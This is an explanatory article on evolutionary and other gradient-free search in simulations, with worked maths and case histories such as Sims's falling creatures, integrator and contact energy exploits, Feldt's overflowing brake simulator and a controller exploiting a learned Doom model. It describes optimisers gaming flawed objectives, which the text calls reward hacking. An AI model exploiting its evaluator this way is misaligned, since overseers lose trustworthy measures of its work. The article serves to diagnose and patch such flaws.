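# Evolutionary and other gradient-free search in simulations, and why it exploits flaws in its objective

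## How gradient-free search works in a simulation

Evolutionary algorithms and other gradient-free optimisers improve a design, controller or program using only the score a simulation returns, and they often find ways to score well that nobody wanted. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, list applications in biology, finance, operational research and neural networks, and observe that the methods do well where people know little in advance about the form of a good solution, which is also where surprises are likely. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked researchers for stories of such surprises, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, sorted into four groups. Two of the groups directly concern unwanted solutions: scoring rules that measured the wrong thing, and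 software bugs that raised the score of any candidate that triggered them.

Suppose an engineer wants a legged robot to walk steadily and scores each controller by how far the simulated robot travels before it falls. Lehman and colleagues use this example. The distance is the *objective*, the number the optimiser has to raise, which evolutionary researchers also call the fitness function. Steady walking is the *intended goal*, which the distance measures only imperfectly. A controller that threw the robot forward in one long dive might cover more ground than one that walked cautiously. The dive would be an *exploit*, a solution that scores high through a flaw in the objective, the simulator or the test, without meeting the intended goal. Machine-learning researchers call raising the score this way *reward hacking*. The *evaluator* is whatever turns a candidate into a score. Here it is the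 simulator plus a few lines of code that measure distance, but elsewhere it may be a test suite or another model. A controller can also walk properly in the simulator and stumble on the real machine, and roboticists call that loss of performance the *reality gap*.

An *analytic gradient* is the exact derivative of the score with respect to each parameter, computed through the system that produces the score. For a walking controller with a thousand parameters, it would be a list of a thousand numbers, each giving the rate at which the distance walked changes as one parameter changes. *Gradient-free optimisation* uses only the scores of the candidates it tries. A common explanation for exploits is that the search lacks an analytic gradient. Assessing that explanation requires knowing which derivatives a simulation has and which of them each method uses.

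### Why simulations often give no usable gradient

A physics simulator advances a state (the positions and velocities of every body) in small time steps. Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey of simulators that compute derivatives, write one step as

sₜ₊₁ = Φ(sₜ; θ)

where θ stands for the parameters under optimisation and Φ for the simulator's update rule. The chain rule then gives the effect of θ on the final state. Every step contributes a term, and each term contains a product of matrices, one for each later step, which describe how a small change in one state alters the next. A backward sweep through these products yields the derivative of the score with respect to all the parameters at once, at a cost in computing time that does not grow with their number. Changing each parameter separately and rerunning the simulation would take a thousand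 extra runs for a thousand parameters. So the saving is large, but it depends on every step having a derivative that carries some information.

Contact between bodies is a frequent obstacle to gradient-based search. Two simulated bodies are either apart, with no force between them, or touching, in which case they stick or slide. Each regime has its own derivatives, and at the border between two regimes the derivative may jump or fail to exist. Contact can also erase information. Shu and colleagues describe a ball that drops onto a table and comes to rest in the same place whatever height it fell from. The derivative of its final position with respect to the height is zero, so a better method of differentiation would not recover a signal. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a jump, in which the task is to throw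 a ball as far as possible past a wall and a tiny change in the throw decides whether the ball clears the wall or hits it.

If-then rules in the code have a similar effect. Differentiating a program gives the derivative of the branch that ran, which contains no information about the other branch. If a rule awards one point when the robot crosses a line, the slope of the score is zero on both sides of the line. Discrete design choices, such as how many legs a robot has or whether a program contains an instruction, have no slope at all.

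In a chaotic system, the derivative exists but is useless. Small differences grow from step to step, and the long product of matrices grows with them, so two almost identical runs give wildly different gradients. Suh and colleagues show this on a chaotic double pendulum, where the exact derivatives became noisier than estimates made from scores alone as the simulated time lengthened. Shu and colleagues repeatedly launched a chain of masses and springs between two walls, with starting conditions that differed by about one part in a million. The spread of the resulting gradients grew roughly seventy-fold between 40 and 1,300 time steps. With a single wall, which the chain hit only once, the spread stayed flat. Shu and colleagues do not call the two-wall case chaotic, because they did not take the measurement that would establish it.

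Much simulation software is closed, accepting inputs and returning outputs without providing code to compute derivatives. This is manageable when there are few parameters. Shu and colleagues' PhysAvatar system, for example, recovers three properties of a garment from video by changing each one slightly in turn and rerunning a cloth simulator that had no analytic gradient. The method is impractical for a controller with a million parameters, because each gradient estimate would take about a million reruns.

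Simulators that supply derivatives have become more common. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) lists Brax, Nimble, the Tiny Differentiable Simulator and NVIDIA's Warp. *Isaac Lab* (2025) includes differentiability among the stated aims of Newton, an open-source engine that NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research developed together. Shu and colleagues report that only some of Newton's solvers supply derivatives, and that MuJoCo Warp, one of its main back ends, supplies none. Training with simulator gradients has had practical successes, including a walking controller for a four-legged robot that ran on the physical machine without further training.

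Even a correct derivative may not help the search. Suh and colleagues simulated one block pushing another towards a target, with the contact modelled as a spring. Exact derivatives gave faster progress than estimates from scores alone when the spring was soft, but the estimates did better when it was a hundred times stiffer. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, found a similar result on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, after making its contacts fifty times stiffer than usual. Training on scores alone beat training on simulator derivatives alone, and a mixture that gave more weight to whichever estimate was less noisy beat both. They attribute the difficulty on such benchmarks mainly to noise in the gradient, and much less to the bias that jumps in the score introduce. By 2026, engineers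 can obtain gradients for many more simulations than they could a decade earlier, but using scores alone may still work better for tasks with many stiff contacts.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A *genetic algorithm* keeps the better candidates in a population and makes new ones from them by mutation and recombination. Vié and colleagues distinguish the *genotype*, the string of symbols that the algorithm copies and alters, from the *phenotype*, the thing the string describes. The algorithm scores each candidate on its phenotype. For a simulated robot, the genotype might be a list of numbers, and the phenotype the body and movements that the simulator builds from it.

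Vié and colleagues mention a toy problem, counting the ones in a string of bits, that is small enough to work through by hand. This example uses six-bit strings and a population of four.

1. **Start.** The algorithm draws the strings at random, so as to spread them over the space of possible solutions: 110100, 011011, 000100 and 101110.
2. **Evaluate.** The evaluator counts the ones and returns 3, 4, 1 and 4, an average of 3.
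3. **Select.** The algorithm keeps the two strings that scored 4 and discards the others. Many versions instead pick parents by lot, with better odds for higher scores.
4. **Recombine.** It cuts both parents after the third bit and swaps the tails, which gives 011110 and 101011. Both children score 4.
5. **Mutate.** It flips each bit of the children with a small probability. Suppose one flip occurs, in the first bit of the first child, which becomes 111110 and scores 5.

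The two parents and two children form the next generation, which has an average score of 4.25, and the algorithm returns to the evaluation step. It stops when a candidate reaches a target score or after a set number of generations.

The algorithm never uses information about why a string scored as it did. If the counting code had a bug that returned 100 for the string 000000, the algorithm would keep that string when it appeared and fill the population with its descendants. Lehman and colleagues compare this kind of selection to horse breeding, in which people choose the parents for a trait they want. Some experiments have no explicit objective. Digital organisms compete for memory or processor time, and those that copy themselves most successfully spread.

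### One update of an evolution strategy

An *evolution strategy* (ES) samples candidates around a centre, usually with Gaussian noise, and moves the centre towards those that score well. Unlike the genetic algorithm above, it throws every sampled candidate away after use and carries only the centre forward. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, who used the method to train language models, give the standard update:

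θ ← θ + α · (1/(Nσ)) · Σ Rₙ εₙ

Here θ is the centre, a list of all the parameters. N is the number of candidates in the round, and n labels them from 1 to N. εₙ is a list of random numbers, as long as θ, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Candidate n has the parameters θ + σεₙ, where σ sets how far the candidates scatter. Rₙ is its score from the evaluator, Σ means a sum over all N candidates, and α, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Each round perturbs the parameters N times, scores each version, and moves the centre along the average of the perturbations, weighted by their scores.

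Suppose a single parameter θ has the score −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3, and the centre starts at 2 with σ = 0.1. If the two random draws are +1 and −1, the candidates are 2.1 and 1.9, and their scores are −0.81 and −1.21. The weighted sum is −0.81 + 1.21 = 0.40. Dividing by Nσ = 0.2 gives 2, the exact derivative of the score at θ = 2. With α = 0.1, the centre moves to 2.2. Real draws are rarely this convenient, so the estimates usually scatter around the derivative.

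What the formula estimates is the gradient of a smoothed score. Write J(θ) for the average of R(θ + σε) over all possible Gaussian draws, that is, the score blurred over a neighbourhood whose width σ sets. Moving θ shifts the cloud of candidates and leaves the function R as it was, so the derivative acts on the density of the Gaussian, which has a known formula. The result is

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · E[R(θ + σε) ε]

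where E stands for the average over draws, and the update replaces that average with a mean over N samples. R itself needs no derivative. It may have jumps, and J will still be smooth.

Suh and colleagues use a step function to show what this buys. Let the score be 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. Its exact derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so averaging exact derivatives over random perturbations also gives zero, with no scatter to warn anyone that something is wrong. The blurred score meanwhile rises smoothly, and its slope at the threshold is 1/(σ√(2π)), about 4 when σ is 0.1. An evolution strategy picks up that slope because some of its candidates land on each side. (Blurring also lowers very narrow peaks, which matters when the peak is an exploit.)

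Qiu and colleagues rescale the scores in each round to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and absorb the factor 1/σ into the learning rate. Without the rescaling, if every candidate scored around 1,000, the sum would consist mostly of the random perturbations. Qiu and colleagues also store only the random seeds, from which any processor can regenerate the perturbations, so many machines can score candidates in parallel while exchanging very little data.

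### Other gradient-free methods

Covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) learns both the centre and the shape of the distribution it samples from. If candidates that changed two parameters together have scored well, later samples spread further in that direction. CMA-ES has to store a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters, about half a million distinct numbers for a thousand parameters, so people use it mostly on smaller problems.

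Genetic programming is evolutionary search in which the candidates are programs, often stored as trees of instructions or mathematical operators. Recombination swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another, and the evaluator runs the resulting program to score it.

Bayesian optimisation suits simulations that take so much computation that only tens or hundreds of runs are practical. It fits a *surrogate model*, a fast learned approximation of the simulation, to all the scores so far. It then runs the simulation on a candidate whose predicted score is high or very uncertain.

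Random search draws candidates independently from a fixed distribution and keeps the best. Since no draw depends on an earlier score, it serves as a baseline. A more elaborate method that cannot beat it gains nothing from using its earlier results.

All of these methods optimise the score directly. Novelty search instead rewards behaviour unlike anything seen before, and MAP-Elites, the best-known *quality-diversity* algorithm, keeps the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behaviour.

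### Differentiating a policy and differentiating a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a function (usually a neural network) that maps an observation to an action, to raise a score collected over many steps. People usually call it gradient-based, and its software does compute exact derivatives. But in *model-free* reinforcement learning, which includes most of the best-known methods, the software does not compute derivatives through the simulator.

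The estimator that Suh and colleagues analyse makes this visible. The policy chooses an action at each step h, and the algorithm adds Gaussian noise wₕ with standard deviation σ to that action. After the run it multiplies the total score V by a sum over the steps:

(1/σ²) · V · Σ (∂π/∂θ)ᵀ wₕ

The term ∂π/∂θ is the derivative of the policy's action with respect to the policy's parameters. The formula depends on the simulator only through the observations it produced during the run and the single number V, so it works unchanged even if the simulator is discontinuous or its code is inaccessible. If the task has a single step and the action equals the parameters, then ∂π/∂θ is the identity, the noise w equals σε, and the formula reduces to Vε/σ, the same expression as in the evolution strategy. The practical difference is that an evolution strategy perturbs the parameters once per run, whereas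 this estimator perturbs the actions at every step.

Training through a differentiable simulator takes the additional derivative, that of the score through the physics.

| Method | Uses the policy's derivative | Uses the simulator's derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, evolution strategy | no | no |
| Model-free reinforcement learning, e.g. PPO | yes | no |
| Training through a differentiable simulator, e.g. SHAC | yes | yes |

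PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used model-free algorithm, while SHAC (short-horizon actor-critic) backpropagates through short stretches of simulation. *End-to-End and Highly-Efficient Differentiable Simulation for Robotics* (2024) compares the two and reports that SHAC learned from fewer samples, but that its gradients can become highly unstable when contacts are stiff. Many model-free methods also train a second network to predict future scores, and some differentiate that network. Because the network is the learner's own approximation, its derivative is not the simulator's derivative.

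PPO, in the middle row, uses gradients, but none of them pass through the game. When an agent trained by PPO finds a bug in a game, that is evidence that exploits do not require an evolutionary algorithm, but it cannot show what an optimiser would do with the analytic gradient of the score.

### Ordinary failures

Gradient-free search can also fail without exploiting anything, and the usual sign is a score that stops rising. The most common complaint is the amount of computation required, since every candidate needs its own simulation. Vié and colleagues note that larger populations often converge in fewer generations but can sharply increase the computation. Noise adds to the problem because a mediocre candidate may score well by luck, and halving the random error of an estimate takes four times as many samples. A genetic algorithm can also converge prematurely, when the descendants of one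 early success take over the population and recombination can only combine near-copies. Search also tends to become harder as the number of parameters grows. Qiu and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which the complexity of exploring in parameter space rises with the square of the number of parameters. Their own experiments suggest that this is a poor guide to some large problems. They trained models with billions of parameters using 30 candidates per update, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on models with at most a few million parameters.

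## Virtual creatures that exploited simulated physics

In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated animals, built of rigid blocks, that swam, walked, jumped, followed a light and fought over a cube. His video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows the successes, and he also released outtakes of creatures that had cheated in ways he did not expect. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, later explained that some creatures in the early runs had exploited the way he measured movement, while others had exploited errors in the simulated physics.

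### What Sims evolved

The genotype was a graph in which each node specified a block's dimensions, the joint that attached it to its parent, and the limits of that joint, beyond which a spring pushed it back. A node could point to itself, so a short genotype could produce a long chain of segments. It could also point several times to another node, which produced copies of a limb. Each node also contained a small control network. Sensors measured joint angles, contact and, for some tasks, the direction of a light. The network's units added, multiplied or compared these signals, and some generated their own waves. The outputs set the torques at the joints. Body and controller therefore evolved together without Sims specifying either.

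A typical population had 300 creatures, and each test lasted about ten simulated seconds. The highest-scoring fifth survived, and their offspring filled the other places, with higher scorers producing more offspring. About 40 per cent of the offspring were mutated copies of one parent. The rest combined two parents, by crossover or by grafting part of one graph onto another. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. Sims did many separate runs and inspected the best creatures from each.

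### Scores that rewarded falling and unfolding

To evolve walking, Sims scored each creature by its average ground velocity over ten seconds. He hoped they would move using limbs or snake-like motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, and some turned somersaults to extend the motion.

A rough calculation shows why evolution favoured tall creatures that fell over. When a uniform pole H metres tall topples without slipping, its centre of mass moves H/2 metres horizontally. Averaged over ten seconds, that is a speed of H/20 metres per second, so a ten-metre pole scores 0.5 metres per second without using a joint. The score rises steadily with height, and a single mutation that lengthens a block can make a creature taller. Walking needs both suitable joints and torques that act in the right order, and a creature with only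 one of these may not move at all.

Sims repaired the test by letting each creature collapse before he measured anything. The simulator ran without friction or muscle forces until the centre of mass had stopped sinking, which used up the energy stored in the initial pose. In the contests over the cube, a tall creature could win by falling on it, so Sims also made each contestant start behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, which forced taller bodies to start further back.

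The swimming score had a similar weakness, since one good push at the start could carry a creature some distance. Sims therefore gave more weight to velocity in the last part of the test. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt his system in 1999 and 2000 on ordinary PCs with a commercial physics engine. Their early populations often filled up with "one push" swimmers, which beat most random creatures but could not easily mutate to produce a repeated stroke. Giving more weight to later velocities helped somewhat, but less than it had for Sims, and many runs still got stuck. To save computing time, they also stopped testing creatures that had moved too little by the halfway point, which may have favoured those that moved early.

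Taylor and Massey also found creatures that began the test folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass and was scored as travel. They tried other measures, including the distance covered by the body part that moved least, which gives little credit to a creature that leaves part of itself at the start. They concluded that there often seemed to be an undesired way to score highly, whatever the measure. A careful enough measure could presumably exclude each of these ways, but they had wanted to describe the desired behaviour in general terms and leave the details to evolution.

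Peter Krcah ran into two such problems when he evolved creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. Most creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some runs produced a tall, motionless tower, which scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had begun closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower would earn nothing.

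Some jumps now scored almost ten times better than before. Krcah watched the creatures and saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, the heavy end fell, and the foot swung up. Because the score measured the height of the block that had started lowest, which was the foot, it counted this somersault as a very high jump.

Sims had instead measured jumping by the maximum height of the creature's lowest part. If the simulator works out which part is lowest at every instant, this measure prevents both of Krcah's exploits, because the whole body has to leave the ground at once to score well. The tower's base is always on the ground, and when the pole's foot is in the air, its head is near the floor. A creature could still score well if a simulator error threw its whole body into the air.

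### Energy from the integrator

Sims's simulator at first used explicit Euler integration, the simplest rule for advancing a simulation by one time step, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during the step. Lehman and colleagues report that this rule worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when parts moved fast, and that some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts quickly and travel through the water at unrealistic speeds.

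A block on a spring shows where the extra energy comes from. Let x be its displacement, v its velocity and ω its angular frequency, in radians per second. The spring gives it an acceleration of −ω²x, and its energy per unit of mass, E = ½(v² + ω²x²), should stay constant. One Euler step gives

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h vₙ

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − h ω² xₙ

When the new values go into the formula for the energy, the terms containing the product xv cancel, leaving

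Eₙ₊₁ = (1 + ω²h²) Eₙ

The energy grows at every step, wherever the block is. On a graph of v against ωx, the true motion follows a circle, but an Euler step moves along a tangent and so always ends outside the circle.

Suppose the time step is 0.01 seconds. A block with ω = 10, about one and a half swings per second, gains 1 per cent more energy at each step and has about 2.7 times its original energy after one second (100 steps). With ω = 100, about sixteen swings per second, the energy doubles at every step. As long as ωh is small, energy grows over a time T by a factor of roughly exp(ω²hT). Doubling the frequency therefore quadruples the exponent, while halving the time step only halves it.

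Twitching in water gains a creature energy only if the integrator adds energy faster than drag removes it. If drag decelerates the block by γv, the block's energy is multiplied on average by 1 − γh + ω²h² per step, so it grows when ω exceeds √(γ/h). For γ = 1 per second and the same time step, this threshold is ω = 10. At ω = 5 the block loses about 0.75 per cent of its energy per step, and a real paddle in water would also lose energy. At ω = 20 it gains 3 per cent per step, so its energy grows about nineteenfold in a second. A simulator can therefore look correct for every slow swimmer its author tests and still add energy to a fast one.

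Small body parts can exploit errors in the simulated physics most easily because they can oscillate faster. On a given spring, a part with a quarter of the mass oscillates twice as fast. Sims also made muscle strength proportional to the cross-sectional area of the parts, while mass grew with volume. A creature shrunk to half its length would have a quarter of the strength and an eighth of the mass, so its muscles could give its parts twice the acceleration. The control networks contained wave generators, so mutations could speed up a twitch by changing a few numbers. A joint driven by muscles is more complicated than a free spring, so the spring formula explains the advantage of speed but doesn't predict exactly how any particular swimmer moved.

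Sims replaced Euler's rule with a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which computes the forces at several points within a step, estimates its own error and adjusts the step size. For the block with ω = 100 and h = 0.01, a classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta step removes about 1 per cent of the energy, whereas Euler's rule doubles it. Updating the velocity first, then moving the block with the new velocity, also remedies this particular error and takes less computation. The energy of the oscillator then fluctuates within fixed bounds, provided that ωh stays below 2.

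### Energy from contact

Sims's jumpers exploited a different part of the simulator, the code that detects and responds to collisions. Lehman and colleagues describe creatures that knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error and sent them impossibly high into the air. Sims fixed the code. No other jumping score would have helped, because these creatures really did leave the simulated ground.

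Nick Cheney and colleagues, extending Sims's work, evolved soft robots that obtained energy from the ground. Each robot was made of cells, some of which were muscles that alternately expanded and contracted, while the others were passive material, hard or soft. The score was the distance the robot's centre of mass travelled in a fixed time. To save computation, the simulator set its time step by a rule of thumb. Bodies with more cells were expected to be less stable, so they got shorter steps, and a very small body got a long one.

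Over the generations the robots shrank to a few cells. With the longer time step, their lowest cells could pass into the ground between steps without the simulator detecting a collision. The physics engine then applied an upward force to correct the overlap, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

The correction adds energy because the simulator applies it late. Simulators often model contact as a spring that pushes back with a force k for each metre of overlap. If a cell of mass m comes down at speed v, the floor should start pushing at the moment of contact, and the cell should lose kinetic energy as it compresses the spring. In the simulation, however, the cell may be just above the floor at one step and a depth d below it at the next, with no force from the floor in between. The cell still has all its kinetic energy, ½mv², and the spring holds another ½kd² that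 didn't come from the cell's motion. If the spring returns all of it, the cell leaves the ground with more energy than it had when it landed.

The depth can be at most vh, the distance the cell covers in one step. The gain, as a fraction of the kinetic energy, is therefore at most

½k(vh)² / ½mv² = (k/m)h² = ω²h²

where ω = √(k/m) is the frequency at which the cell would swing on the contact spring. This is the same quantity that appeared in the Euler error. Engines make contact springs stiff so that objects do not visibly sink into each other, and that makes ω large. If ω is 500 and the step is 0.001 seconds, one landing can add up to 25 per cent. Doubling the step raises the limit to 100 per cent. A body that gains more at each landing than damping and friction take away can keep bouncing without any work from its muscles, and if it is lopsided it will tend to drift.

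The size of their bodies gave Cheney's robots influence over a numerical setting of the simulator that evaluated them. The rule of thumb was probably harmless for robots designed by hand, since few people would build a robot of three or four cells to make the simulator less accurate. To fix the problem, Cheney and colleagues increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and changed the calculation of the time step so that cells sank into the ground less. In the formula, the damping raises the losses at each landing, and the other changes keep h down. Sims's published simulator also limited the overlap directly, by shortening the time step if two objects had newly penetrated each other by more than a set tolerance.

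### Telling the flaws apart, and patching them

A tall creature that falls over would also fall over in a laboratory, because the simulator computed its motion correctly and the flaw was in the score. A twitching swimmer would go nowhere in real water, even if its score expressed exactly what Sims wanted, because the flaw was in the simulated physics. A more accurate integrator would therefore fix only the twitching, while preventing the falling requires a better definition of walking.

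One way to tell them apart is to rerun the winner with a much shorter time step. For the oscillator with ω = 10, cutting the step from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds reduces the false gain over one second from a factor of 2.7 to about 1.1, while a toppling pole would cover nearly the same distance. A shorter step may not remove a programming error such as the corner collision, but comparing the creature's gain in mechanical energy with the work its muscles did would expose the error, because the gain would be larger. Neither test would have caught Krcah's pole, which he found by watching. Lehman and colleagues recommend that researchers regularly look at their simulated solutions for this reason.

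Taylor and Massey needed stability checks throughout their project, even with a professionally written engine. They used a time step of 0.05 seconds and limited the forces at the joints, but some creatures still evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve. Errors built up until the body "exploded" and its parts flew off in random directions. The engine issued warnings when this was about to happen, so they ended a creature's test if the number of warnings passed a threshold or if they detected impossibly high velocities. Without these checks, a burst of numerical error could have counted as locomotion in the score. Shorter time steps would have made explosions rarer but increased the computing time for every test, in a search that tested hundreds of creatures over tens of generations.

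They later found that a newer version of the engine and its rival, Havok, had improved, but that every engine still became unstable in some situations, which evolution would almost inevitably reach. Sims had similarly observed in 1994 that evolving creatures would find any bug that leaked energy, even rounding errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical one. Reinforcement learning can also exploit such flaws, as when agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek used contact errors in the MuJoCo engine. Roboticists sometimes add noise to a simulator so that solutions that depend on its exact errors no longer score well.

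After patching, the searches in these projects found movements the researchers wanted. Sims's runs produced paddlers, water snakes that swam with a wave-like motion, inchworm crawlers and a few creatures with something like legs. Taylor and Massey obtained swimmers that moved like snakes or corkscrews, and several kinds of crawler. They inspected many runs after a few generations and continued only those that looked interesting, so their results depended on both the repaired scores and human judgement.

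## Engineering and learned models used outside their valid range

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher at Chalmers University of Technology, evolved programs to control the brakes that stop a landing aircraft. Lehman and colleagues report that he expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once and seemed to work even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in his evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator and discovered that it could calculate an enormous braking force as zero.

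### The aircraft brake

Feldt's *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998) sets out the requirements for a program that controls the brakes in a system for stopping aircraft. Each aircraft hooks a cable, which pulls tape off two drums, and the brakes press on the drums. The aircraft weigh 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second. The program has to stop each one within 335 metres, without putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable or tape, more than 2.8 g on the pilot, or more force on the hook than the airframe can take. Every 10 metres, it receives the length of tape unwound and the speed of the drum, and sets the brake pressure for the next 10 metres.

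This is hard because no single braking force suits every aircraft. The most energetic aircraft carried 88 million joules, so stopping it in 335 metres takes an average force of about 263 kilonewtons. That force would slow a 4,000-kilogram aircraft at about 6.7 g, more than twice the pilot's limit. The program was not given the mass directly, so it had to infer it from how fast the drum slowed down.

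The overflow made all this unnecessary. If the force came out as zero, the simulator calculated no stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, and the program got the best possible score for gentleness. Search could easily reach forces large enough to overflow. The programs Feldt described in 1998 added, subtracted, multiplied and divided their inputs. 335⁴ is about 12.6 billion, almost six times the largest value a 32-bit signed integer can hold. If the 1997 programs used the same operations, the random programs of the first generation could already have contained such products. An engineer testing the simulator by hand would have tried pressures that real brakes can deliver and seen sensible forces.

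It is less clear what kind of overflow this was. Lehman and colleagues head their account "Floating Point Overflow", but they describe numbers that became too large to store and rolled over to zero, which is how integers behave. A 32-bit integer wraps round when it passes its limit, so a force of 2³² newtons (about 4.3 billion) would be stored as exactly 0. In the usual standard, floating-point numbers that overflow become infinity instead, which would violate every limit in Feldt's list.

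An infinity can still lead to a zero. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives a value called "not a number", and testing whether that value is larger than another always returns false. Suppose the simulator records the greatest force by checking at each step whether the current force exceeds the greatest so far. A force that is "not a number" then never replaces the starting value, which would normally be zero.

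This reading might also explain how a program could score well without braking. The 1998 version heavily penalised an aircraft still moving at the end of the tape, so a real force of zero should have scored badly. A position that was "not a number" would not count as greater than 335 metres, so it would escape the penalty. But this is a reconstruction, and the 1997 score may have been different. Feldt's later paper on the same simulator, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), does not mention the overflow. It confirms that the evolved programs could use floating-point numbers, but this is weak evidence about the variable that overflowed. Lehman and colleagues may also be imprecise about details, since they put the system on an aircraft carrier and Feldt's papers describe a runway.

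A test that rejects only forces above the limit will pass about half of all overflowed integers, because they come out negative, and it will also pass "not a number". A safer evaluator fails every run unless the force is an ordinary number between zero and the limit. Even then, roughly one in 12,000 overflowed integers would wrap round into the permitted range for a limit of 360,000 newtons, and search might find one. Capping the requested pressure at what the brakes can produce, before computing any force, would prevent the overflow.

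Feldt's published results suggest how hard the task was without the loophole, assuming he had closed it by then. He ran the search 80 times, each time with 1,000 programs for 200 generations, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. These programs met all the requirements in 87 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 64 per cent for the worst to 96 per cent for the best. He also warned that the evaluation environment had to be free of errors, because every program was evaluated in it, which made it a "single point of failure".

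Even with correct arithmetic, the simulator would not have been valid for every program, because it left out the inertia of the hydraulics and the oscillations caused by the tape's elasticity. At 100 metres per second, a program sets a new pressure ten times a second, and the simulated brakes apply it immediately. A program that switched between full pressure and none might pass in the simulator and fail on a runway, although Feldt reports no such case.

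The evolved programs also revealed an oddity in the requirements. The specification gave the maximum hook force only for certain combinations of mass and speed, and Feldt found clusters of failures just below those points. He suggested asking the client whether a limit that varied smoothly with mass and speed would be better. None of his 400 programs ever broke the cable limit, so he also raised the possibility of using a weaker, cheaper cable.

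Lehman and colleagues say the overflow led to ideas about using evolution to test software. Feldt's doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), presents a workbench he built to search for test cases that showed a developer something new about a program. He tried it on a short routine meant to return the largest element of a list. The search produced lists that mixed numbers with text, which the routine could not compare, and the developer had to decide how it should handle them.

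### Carbon atoms, a thick lens and piles of rock

Feldt's loophole was a programming error, but a search can also go wrong when the model's code works as intended. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and hoped to find a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow carbon cage. According to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and the genetic algorithm minimised the energy by putting all the atoms at the same point.

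The details of that model are not public, but a standard formula, the Buckingham potential, shows how this can happen. It gives the energy of two atoms a distance r apart as

E(r) = A e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

where A, B and C are positive constants fitted to a material. The first term is repulsion and the second attraction. At the distances found in real materials the two balance sensibly. As r approaches zero, the repulsion levels off at A while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy falls towards minus infinity. A simulation that starts from a realistic arrangement and stays at moderate temperatures rarely gets near this region, because it would first have to cross a barrier of high energy. A genetic algorithm that places atoms anywhere has no barrier to cross.

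The physicists working with Punch changed the model so that atoms could not occupy the same point. The next search again found configurations with very low energies, but they broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Christian Gagné and colleagues used evolution to design a system of lenses. Earlier work with another optimiser had identified two families of designs as probably the best possible, and the evolved design beat them by a factor of two. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The design met the formal specification, and nothing in the account suggests that the optics were wrong, but nobody could use a lens that thick. The specification lacked an upper limit on thickness, which a human designer would never have needed to write down.

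Marc Schoenauer's group tried to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each candidate arrangement with a standard geophysics criterion based on how well the waves lined up. The evolutionary search found arrangements with very high scores, which an expert immediately rejected as chaotic piles of angular rocks. Very different arrangements of rock can produce similar echoes. Geologists had been using the criterion to choose among arrangements that already looked geologically plausible, and success at that task does not show that the criterion can pick out real geology from all possible arrangements.

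In all these cases, people had checked the model in the region where they normally used it, and the search left that region. The checks were evidence only about designs similar to those people had tried. An optimiser that can reach designs of every kind will leave the region whenever the model gives higher scores outside it. Lehman and colleagues make the related point that a fitness function often leaves out what experts know implicitly. The remedy depends on which knowledge is missing. A minimum distance between atoms corrects the physics, a maximum thickness adds a practical requirement, and a genotype that can describe only layers would keep the search within plausible geology. Each of these has to come from someone who knows the subject, and Punch's second attempt suggests that one correction may not be enough.

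### A controller trained inside a learned model of Doom

The valid range of a learned model is narrower, because the model is fitted only to its training data. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber measured the effect this can have in *World Models* (2018), using a task from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player can only move sideways to avoid them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The task counts as solved if a player averages more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive runs, according to their conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018).

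Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random. One neural network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second network, with a memory of earlier events, learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones and the player's action, and to predict whether the player would die. Together the two networks made a substitute for the game. CMA-ES trained a tiny controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this substitute.

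Some early controllers learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it fade away by moving, which does not work in the real game. The random games had contained few such sequences of moves, so the network had little basis for predicting what would follow them. The controller also received the contents of the network's memory as an input, which gave it detailed information about the state of the model it was exploiting.

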